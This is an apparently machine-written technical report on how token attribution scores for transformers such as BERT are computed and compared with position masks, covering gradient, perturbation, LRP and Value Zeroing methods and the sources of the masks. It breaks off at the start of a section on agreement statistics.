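# Comparing attribution scores with token position masks to find where a transformer relies on specific tokens

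## Tokens, attribution scores and position masks

An attribution method gives each token, or piece of the input text, a score for its share in one output of a language model. Researchers use these scores to find out which words a model depends on, but they need a way to check them. One common check is to compare the scores with a position mask, which marks each token 1 if the task should need it and 0 otherwise. If the high scores fall on the 1s, researchers tend to take the match as a sign that the model relies on the marked tokens, though this inference is disputed.

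This report is about transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Much of the research it covers uses BERT, an older Google transformer that fills gaps in text.

### What a transformer computes

Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The transformer then looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a learned table. A stack of layers (twelve in the base version of BERT) updates the vector at each position, and the vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

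Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as a series of additions. Write $x_i^l$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, with $x_i^0$ for the embedding. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feedforward output}$$

The feedforward part works on each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ that position $i$ can draw on. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each hidden state by a learned matrix $W$ and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

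$$\sum_j a_{i,j}\, x_j^{l-1} W$$

In GPT-style models, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions, while in BERT it draws on the whole sentence. Researchers call this passing of information context mixing. It complicates comparing scores with a mask layer by layer, because after a few layers the hidden state at a noun's position also carries information about the noun's neighbours, while the mask still has a 1 at that position.

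After the last layer, the model multiplies a hidden state by one more matrix to get a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When only two candidate tokens matter, their probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits. With logits of 4 and 1, for example, the first token's probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95. Every attribution score is computed for a chosen output, usually a logit or a probability.

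### One sentence and its mask

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses the example "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne." The [MASK] token stands in for a hidden word, and BERT has to choose between "do" and "does". The correct verb is "do" because the subject, "pictures", is plural, although the singular "Martha" is next to the gap and would take "does". The position mask therefore has a 1 at "pictures" and 0 everywhere else. The scores below the mask are invented.

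| | The | pictures | of | Martha | [MASK] | not | disgust | Anne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for "do" | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The one marked token has the highest score, about half of the total. A researcher would conclude that the scores agree with the mask, and many would add that BERT predicted "do" because of "pictures".

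If the scores of "pictures" and "Martha" were swapped, we could not tell from the table whether BERT had relied on the wrong noun and reached the right verb by luck, or the attribution method had produced misleading numbers. The same doubt applies to the original row, though it is less obvious there, since a method biased towards nouns near the start of a sentence would give "pictures" a high score whatever BERT had done.

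(The word "mask" has two other uses nearby. The [MASK] token is part of the input, and an attention mask is the device that hides later tokens from earlier positions in GPT-style models. A position mask is neither: it is the researcher's own annotation, and the model never receives it.)

Attribution methods can give the same word very different scores. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) used *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, to run several of them on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", to which a sentiment classifier gave a 0.92 probability of being positive. SHAP, a method with roots in game theory, gave each "great" a score of 0.35. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the sentence, gave the same two words −0.07 and −0.24, which would make them evidence against a positive rating. In this example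 of one model and one sentence, a mask with 1s on "great" would agree well with SHAP and badly with LIME. A poor match between a mask and attribution scores may therefore have as much to do with the method as with the model.

### Where the 1s come from

Position masks have four main sources, and they differ in what a researcher has to assume.

The mask for the Martha sentence comes from grammar. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* drew its sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ slightly, with one grammatical and the other not, and used an automatic parser to locate the cue word. Besides verbs and their subjects, its sentences cover determiners ("these museums") and pronouns that have to match a noun ("teenagers" and "themselves"). Masks of this kind don't depend on anyone's opinion about which words are important, but they do assume that a model that picks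 the right form uses the cue to do so. The noun determines the verb's form in English, but it is only a guess that BERT uses the noun to choose the verb. The guess is a good one when BERT nearly always answers correctly, which is why the paper kept to tasks on which such models do well.

Most tasks have no such rule, so researchers ask people to mark the evidence. An annotator reads a film review labelled "negative" and highlights the words that justify the label. The highlighted text is called a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with human rationales, from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles of almost 5,000. Using a rationale as a mask assumes that the model relies on the same evidence as the annotator, and that the annotator marked all of it. If a review calls the film dull in two places and the annotator highlights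 only one, the other gets a 0, and a model that used it will appear to have relied on the wrong tokens. To address this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for at least part of the test data in three of the seven datasets.

The annotators' instructions also affect the masks. One of the seven datasets, e-SNLI, asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had to highlight words in both sentences for contradictions, but could highlight words only in the second for the "neither" cases. Because of this rule, the mask in those cases is 0 across the whole first sentence, although a model that compares the two sentences may still rely on tokens there.

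Annotators also don't always agree. For six of their datasets, DeYoung and colleagues report average values of Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, between 0.62 and 0.85. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, gives an agreement coefficient of only 0.46 for the three annotators of HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. With agreement this low, different annotators could easily have produced a rather different mask. Even highlights that everyone accepts may suit people better than models. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which examined models from logistic regression to the transformer RoBERTa, concluded that an explanation can resemble a human rationale and still lack what the model needs for its prediction.

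An experimenter can plant evidence in the text instead of guessing which tokens count as evidence. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up tokens into training texts so that those tokens determined the label, then set the mask to 1 at their positions. This assumes that the model learned the planted rule and follows it in preference to the surrounding text, which the experimenter can check by measuring the model's accuracy.

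More recently, some researchers have used language models to do the highlighting. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 test items, each joining a passage from a story to a passage of science text that answers a question, such as where in a plant photosynthesis takes place. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, marked the answer and the words that support it, and a token got a 1 only if both had marked it. Their agreement (κ = 0.89) was higher than any of the human figures above, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because two models from one company may well share habits. It also doesn't show which words the models under study (among them GPT-J and Phi-3) actually used. The caption to the main results misleadingly refers to alignment with "human-annotated tokens", although the text names only the two models as annotators.

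Mihaila used the same shortcut more cautiously. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training examples for two tasks, classifying sentiment in film reviews and judging whether sentences were grammatical. Two people independently marked the test examples, so the final comparison was with human judgement. Using a model's mask has all the requirements of using a human rationale, and also assumes that the annotating model highlights roughly what a person would.

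Because people highlight words but models compute on tokens, Mihaila and Attanasio et al. both give a 1 to every token in a highlighted word. A rare word that the tokenizer splits into four pieces then counts as four marked tokens and a common word as one, which can slightly favour methods that score rare words highly.

### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers hope to learn how much the model relies on a token, meaning how far its output depends on the information the token carries. If BERT would have switched to "does" had the sentence begun "The picture of Martha", its output relies on whether "picture" is singular or plural. This reliance is a property of the model and exists whether or not anyone has computed a score.

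In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the faithfulness of an explanation should be kept distinct from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more plausible, trust the classifier more when they saw them, and make better decisions as a result. But the highlights would not be faithful, because they would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer.

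The reverse happens with real models. Bastings and colleagues mention BERT classifiers, trained on film reviews, whose predictions depend little on the prose when the review contains a rating like "3 out of 10". Faithful scores for such a classifier would be highest on the rating. If an annotator had highlighted the complaints about the plot instead, the mask would have 0s on the rating. The faithful scores would then match the mask poorly, while scores from a worse method that favours emotional words would match it well.

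Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will always be wrong on some inputs. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

### How the practice began

The practice of judging explanations by whether they agree grew out of a debate about attention. Researchers had been displaying attention weights as heat maps over the text, assuming that heavily weighted words were responsible for the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that the weights should then agree with other measures of importance. They tested this with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. They compared the attention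 ranking of words with each of the other two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On single sentences from film reviews, the average τ was about 0.4 for gradients and a little over 0.3 for leave-one-out scores. For distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, both averages were near 0.1.

These models were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with one that transforms each word on its own, the correlation with gradients on the film sentences rose to 0.69. The weights seem to make better explanations when each hidden state represents a single word, which context mixing prevents in a transformer. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, describes the correlation experiment as a test of consistency, because they reason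 that attention cannot be a valid explanation if it disagrees with other measures of importance.

Jain and Wallace compared one list of scores with another, without a position mask. Such a comparison is informative only if one of the lists can be trusted. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on DistilBERT, a small transformer, using five attribution methods alongside attention. The average τ was below 0.3 for every pair of methods on every dataset, except when they paired a version of SHAP with the method it builds on. When the methods disagree this much, it is hard to see how any of them could serve as the standard for the others.

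A mask provides an external standard for judging attribution scores. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues ranked tokens by their scores and measured how well the ranking put the human-highlighted ones at the top. They held that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the highlighted words, so they added separate tests in which they removed tokens and observed how the prediction changed. The *ferret* library later included both kinds of test and kept the same division, classifying comparison with human highlights as plausibility and token removal as faithfulness. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used cue words instead of human highlights and made the comparison at every layer. This form of comparison makes it most tempting to infer that the model relied on the marked tokens.

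Researchers interpret a strong match between attribution scores and a position mask in three ways. Some consider it good evidence of reliance, provided someone has verified that the model uses the marked tokens. Others think it shows only plausibility, because the mask records what people expect of the model. The strictest view is that scores and masks cannot show reliance at all, and that a researcher has to change the input and see whether the output changes.

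## How attribution scores are computed

Attribution methods don't all measure the same thing, so how much a match between their scores and a position mask can show depends on the method. Gradient methods use derivatives to measure how the output responds to small changes in each token's vector. Perturbation methods remove or alter part of the input, or something inside the model, and record the effect.

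In the formulas below, $f$ is the chosen output, such as BERT's logit for "do". The text has $n$ tokens, and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, a vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 768 in the base version of BERT).

### Gradients

The gradient of $f$ with respect to a token's embedding is a vector of the same size as the embedding:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Each of the gradient's $d$ entries is the rate at which $f$ changes when one coordinate of the embedding changes and everything else stays the same. To compute the gradient, a program runs the model on the text (a forward pass) and then applies the chain rule from the output back to the embeddings (a backward pass). One backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens.

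A score has to be a single number, so the researcher must reduce the $d$ entries to one. The simplest options are the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the mean:

$$\|g_i\|_1=\sum_k |g_{i,k}| \qquad \|g_i\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_k g_{i,k}^2} \qquad \bar g_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{i,k}$$

The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient both measure how sensitive the output is to the token's embedding, regardless of direction. They can rank tokens differently because the L1 norm gives relatively higher scores to gradients that are spread over many coordinates. For example, the gradient (3, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (2, 2) (3 versus 2.83) but a smaller L1 norm (3 versus 4).

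Positive and negative entries of the gradient cancel in the mean. A token with the gradient (5, −5) gets a mean of 0 even though the output is very sensitive to it. Apart from a constant factor, the mean is the rate at which $f$ changes when every coordinate of the embedding rises by the same amount, and that direction has no obvious connection to anything about a word.

Gradient × input also uses the embedding itself:

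$$x_i \cdot g_i=\sum_k x_{i,k}\, g_{i,k}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. The estimate assumes that the slope of $f$ stays the same from the actual input to the zero vector. This is true of a linear model, so the estimate is exact there, but it can be inaccurate for a transformer because the slope can change a great deal between those two points.

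*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how gradient × input can fail, using the function $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower $f$ from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

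### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by averaging gradients over a range of inputs. The researcher picks a baseline $x'$ to stand for absent information and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The score for coordinate $k$ of token $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_{i,k}=(x_{i,k}-x'_{i,k})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\,d\alpha$$

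and the token's score is the sum over its coordinates. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in $f$.

This is no coincidence. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness:

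$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total rise. If the logit for "do" is 4 on the sentence and 1 at the baseline, the scores sum to 3. Completeness fixes only the total, so many ways of dividing the 3 among the tokens would satisfy it.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total of the scores to within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend checking the total and using more points if it is off.

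The baseline is harder to choose. For images, a black picture naturally represents nothing, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a complete lack of importance. They admit that no real text has such an embedding. In *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, Bau Lab lists padding tokens, [MASK] tokens, the average embedding and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

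Any token whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of exactly 0, because $x_i-x'_i=0$. With a baseline made of [MASK] tokens, the [MASK] in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" therefore scores 0 regardless of how BERT uses it, while a zero baseline usually gives it a nonzero score. The scores of the other words can change too, since the path now passes through different inputs. Researchers can average the scores over several baselines to avoid depending on one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores sum to the output minus the average baseline output.

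Gradient × input implicitly uses a baseline of zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their method, DeepLIFT, makes the baseline explicit and requires less computation than integrated gradients. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network in a single backward pass.

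The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice, since Sundararajan and colleagues note that other paths satisfy completeness too. They defend the straight line as the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same value and the same role. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. A researcher can still question whether those axioms are the right ones for text.

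### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output and divides it among the neurons one layer down, then divides each neuron's share again, until it reaches the input. The total, called relevance, should stay the same at every layer. Take a linear step in which neuron $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij}=x_iW_{ij}$. The usual rule divides its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to those contributions:

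$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_k z_{kj}\big)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to 0. If two inputs contribute 8 and 2 to a neuron with relevance 5, they receive about 4 and 1. When an activation function acts on a single number, the relevance passes through unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. A token's score is the sum of the relevance over its coordinates.

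In networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, the basic version of LRP reduces to gradient × input. Transformers need further rules because each attention head multiplies two computed quantities, which the rule for linear steps doesn't cover. The head computes the weight $a_{i,j}$ by comparing position $i$'s query vector with position $j$'s key vector, then multiplies the weight by position $j$'s value vector.

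*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compares two ways to pass relevance back through attention. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then uses a first-order approximation to pass the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP therefore gives tokens some credit for attracting attention as well as for the information they supply.

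Both take about as much compute as a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to forecasting models. It uses a formulation based on AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient, so one backward pass is enough.

The equal split can make scores depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. You and colleagues demonstrate this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to LRP on this ground, arguing that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical attributions.

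You et al. also compared both versions with leave-one-out scores on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. The average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, although AttnLRP did slightly better on a test that removes tokens cumulatively in order of their scores. The lower correlation counts against AttnLRP only if leave-one-out scores are the right standard, and they have a serious blind spot, described below.

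### Scores for hidden states

Nothing in these formulas requires $x_i$ to be an embedding. We can cut the network after layer $l$ and treat the output as a function of the hidden states $x_1^l,\dots,x_n^l$. Gradient × input then becomes

$$x_i^l\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i^l}$$

and the norms and the mean change in the same way. A backward pass goes through every layer on its way to the embeddings, so a single pass supplies the gradients for all of them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used this approach to compute gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scores at each layer of BERT. Relevance propagation can stop early as well: *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) ends it at whichever layer is of interest.

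Integrated gradients need a new baseline at each layer, made of hidden states instead of embeddings. One option is a set of zero vectors. Another is to run the model on a baseline text and record its hidden states at layer $l$, which is how Shrikumar and colleagues set the reference values for neurons inside a network. The two can differ considerably, because a text of only [MASK] tokens still produces hidden states far from zero. Each layer also has its own path, so using fifty points at each of BERT's twelve layers takes 600 gradient computations, although those for higher layers are shorter because they can start from the hidden states.

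Context mixing also changes what the score means. At position 2 of the Martha sentence, the score is for the word "pictures" only at the embedding layer. After BERT's last layer, the logits for the gap depend only on the hidden state at [MASK], so the gradient at position 2 is exactly 0 however much the model relied on "pictures".

### Removing tokens

As a formula, the leave-one-out score is

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

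To compute a token's attribution score, a researcher runs the model on the full text and records the output $f$, then removes the token, runs the model again and subtracts the new output from $f$. Scoring all $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ forward passes and no gradients. A positive score means the output fell without the token, so the token had supported it.

There are several ways to remove a token. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averaged the results of three: deleting the token and closing the gap, setting the attention weights on it to 0, and replacing it with [MASK]. Each leaves the model with a different input, possibly one unlike anything in its training data, so the score partly reflects how the token was removed.

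*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls its version the blank-out score. The output is the probability of the correct word when the softmax covers only the two candidates, such as "were" and "is". In one example, replacing the plural subject "pictures" with a token for unknown words lowered that probability by 0.99. Gradient-based methods tended to highlight "hat", a singular noun in the same sentence that could have misled the model.

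A chatbot's output is usually a long response instead of one word. For this case Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of the response $r$ with and without knowledge of a token in the prompt $p$:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

The denominator is an average over every token that could stand at position $i$, weighted by how probable the model finds each one given the rest of the prompt. This keeps the inputs more natural than deleting the token or replacing it with a placeholder would, but the sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary, which is tens of thousands in most models. The weighting also makes predictable tokens look unimportant. If the prompt contains "the United States of America", the rest of the phrase makes "America" almost certain, so the average will be close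 to the original probability and "America" will score about 0 even if the model uses it.

Span occlusion removes several neighbouring tokens at once. This helps when the tokenizer has split a word into four pieces, because removing one piece may change little while the other three still identify the word. Sliding a window of $k$ tokens across a text of $n$ tokens takes $n-k+1$ passes in addition to the original one. The score belongs to the span as a whole, so it doesn't show which token inside the span was responsible, and it may not equal the sum of the tokens' leave-one-out scores. Testing every combination of tokens is impractical for all but the shortest texts, because a sentence of 20 tokens already has more than a million combinations.

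LIME samples the combinations instead, making each altered copy of the text by removing a random set of tokens. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a copy keeps token $i$ and 0 if not. LIME fits its linear model by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_iz_i\Big)^2$$

where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the token's score. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the copies may all lie in a region where the output is flat, in which case LIME has the same trouble with saturation as a plain gradient.

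SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time. A token's Shapley value is the change in output when it arrives, averaged over all the orders in which the tokens could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all tokens and $S$ is the set already present. Computing this exactly would require evaluating every combination of tokens, so SHAP approximates it.

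### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced, makes a change inside a layer and leaves the input alone. To measure how much position $i$ draws on position $j$, it replaces $j$'s value vector with zeros in every attention head, computes the rest of the layer as usual, and compares the new hidden state at $i$ with the original:

$$C_{i,j}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big)$$

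In this formula, $\tilde x_i$ is the normal hidden state after the layer, and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ is the same state computed without $j$'s value vector. The score is 0 if the two point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. For the Martha sentence, the researcher would take the row of scores for [MASK].

Value Zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Suppose a head at [MASK] gives a weight of 0.6 to "pictures", 0.3 to "Martha" and 0.1 to everything else. If we blocked attention to "pictures", the remaining weights would have to sum to one again, and the weight on "Martha" would rise from 0.3 to 0.75. The hidden state would then change both because "pictures" was missing and because "Martha" had more influence. Value Zeroing keeps the weight on "Martha" at 0.3 and removes only what "pictures" contributed.

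The formula does not include $f$, so a high score means only that a token altered a hidden state in one layer. That change may be unrelated to the choice between "do" and "does". To score the whole model, the paper combines the layers using rollout, which multiplies each layer's matrix of scores by those of the layers below. The result still measures how information mixes, not how it affects a particular logit.

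### One backward pass or many forward passes

The methods differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Computation for a text of $n$ tokens |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm or mean, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point, usually 20–300 points |
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ forward passes |
| Occlusion with a window of $k$ tokens | $n-k+2$ forward passes |
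| LIME | 1 forward pass per altered copy |
| Value Zeroing, all layers | each layer $n$ more times, or about $n$ forward passes |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. For the eight words of the Martha sentence, leave-one-out therefore takes little compute, less than integrated gradients with 50 points. For the medical articles in ERASER, it would need thousands of forward passes, while gradient × input needs one backward pass. Much of the interest in gradient methods comes from this difference, and You and colleagues explicitly treat LRP as a fast substitute for leave-one-out. But a substitute is only useful if it measures the same thing, and two very small functions show that it may not.

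### Two functions with two tokens

Suppose a text has two tokens, each represented by a single number that is 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

The first function is $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, which reaches its maximum as soon as one token is present. A classifier might behave this way on a film review that calls the plot "dull" and the acting "wooden", if either word is enough for it to label the review negative. Shrikumar and colleagues use essentially this function to illustrate saturation.

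At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is in the flat region, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0 for each token. Leave-one-out also gives 0, because $\min(1,\,0+1)$ is still 1. For integrated gradients, the path from the baseline is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The slope for each token is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the average is 0.5 and each token scores 0.5. Removing both tokens lowers the output from 1 to 0.

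The other function is $x_1x_2$, which needs both tokens. A classifier might treat "not" and "good" this way if it detects a complaint only when they appear together. The gradient for each token is the other token's value, so at (1, 1) gradient × input gives 1 and 1. Removing either token makes the product 0, so leave-one-out also gives 1 and 1. On the path $(\alpha,\alpha)$ the slope for each token is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5, so integrated gradients give 0.5 and 0.5.

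| | $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Change when both tokens go | 1 | 1 |

These numbers differ because the methods measure different quantities, not because any of them is mistaken. Gradient × input extrapolates linearly from the slope at the actual input. Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when one token is removed and the rest stay. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline among the tokens. The methods agree only for simple functions, such as linear ones.

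A token can therefore have a score of 0 even if the model uses it. The output of the first function depends entirely on the two tokens, yet two of the three methods give both a score of 0. If a position mask had a 1 at each token, the leave-one-out scores wouldn't match it, even though the output depends on both. Integrated gradients give both tokens nonzero scores, but these are the same whether either token suffices or both are necessary. On $x_1x_2$ the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 while the output is 1, so they can't be shares of the output.

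The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions. The token added first gets all the credit for $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, and the token added last gets all the credit for $x_1x_2$, so averaging over both orders gives each token half. LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the original and the three altered copies. If all four have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions. If the copy without any tokens has almost no weight, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. This weighting, which papers may mention only briefly, can therefore determine whether LIME gives a redundant token half of the credit or none.

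Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to $x_1$, the smaller number, because it alone limits the output along the path. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. They call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right, so the search for a single correct score looks rather hopeless.

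### Signed scores, absolute values and norms

Gradient × input and leave-one-out scores can be negative, which means that the token counted against the chosen output. Norms, attention weights and Value Zeroing scores are never negative. Discarding the sign can change which token ranks highest.

The example below uses three tokens from a review that calls a film brilliant but dull. The output is the logit for "positive". The numbers are invented, and each embedding has only two coordinates.

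| | brilliant | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient | (0.4, 0.3) | (−1, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.50 | 1.12 | **2.06** |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.35 | −0.25 | **1.25** |
| Gradient × input | **1.2** | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value of gradient × input | 1.2 | **1.5** | 0.5 |

The same backward pass gives three different rankings of the tokens. Signed gradient × input puts "brilliant" first and "dull" last. Taking absolute values moves "dull" to the top. The gradient norm puts "film" first because the output is very sensitive to the second coordinate of its embedding, even though that coordinate is 0. A mask that marks only "brilliant" would agree best with the signed scores, while a mask that marks both adjectives would agree best with the absolute values.

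Whether to use signed scores or their absolute values depends on what the annotator marked, which the mask's 0s and 1s don't show. If the annotator marked the evidence for a positive rating, a strong negative score on a marked word suggests disagreement, and taking the absolute value would hide it. If the mask marks every word that should matter, including words that count against the output, absolute values fit better. With integrated gradients, however, taking absolute values means the scores no longer add up to the change in output. For example, two tokens with scores of 3 and −2 account for a rise of 1, but their absolute values sum to 5.

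Keeping the sign is only worthwhile if the sign is right. Liu and colleagues devised the faithfulness violation test to check this. They find the token $x^*$ with the largest absolute score $w(x^*)$, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$\Delta C=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus x^*})$$

A score counts as a violation if it and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. This happens, for example, when a method gives a token a high positive score but the model becomes more confident without that token.

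In recurrent and convolutional models with attention, the largest gradient × input score had the wrong sign in 12.1% of cases on average, compared with 42.5% for random scores. In two transformers that answer questions about photographs, it had the wrong sign in 50.1% of cases, which makes its sign no more informative than a coin toss. That was slightly worse than the 46.8% for random scores, while the rate for integrated gradients was 41.9%.

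These figures may not apply directly to BERT and the Martha sentence, because the two transformers' tokens included image regions as well as words. The test also counts even a tiny rise in confidence as a full violation, and it has the problems that come with removing tokens. But Liu and colleagues found that violations generally became more frequent as they added layers to the simpler models, which makes it less likely that the problem is limited to photographs.

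Liu and colleagues' results for attention show how much the sign can matter. On Yelp reviews, raw attention weights, which are always positive, led to violations in 31% of cases. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced this to 2%, while using the absolute value of the gradient instead gave 15%.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* converted all its scores to positive numbers that sum to one for each sentence before comparing them with the cue words. This puts very different methods on one scale, but it can lower a method's agreement with the mask if the conversion drops minus signs. For example, a method might give "Martha" a negative score for pushing BERT towards "does". Without the minus sign, "Martha" takes some of the total from "pictures", so the agreement falls even though the method correctly identified which noun supported "do" and which opposed it.

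## How agreement between scores and a mask is measured

To report how well attribution scores agree with position masks across hundreds of texts, a researcher has to reduce the comparison for each text to one number. Several statistics do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same scores. Some also depend on factors unrelated to the model, such as the length of the text or the number of marked tokens.

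### Six statistics

Suppose a text has ten tokens and the mask marks two of them. When we sort the tokens from highest score to lowest, the marked ones come first and fourth.

| Place in the ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
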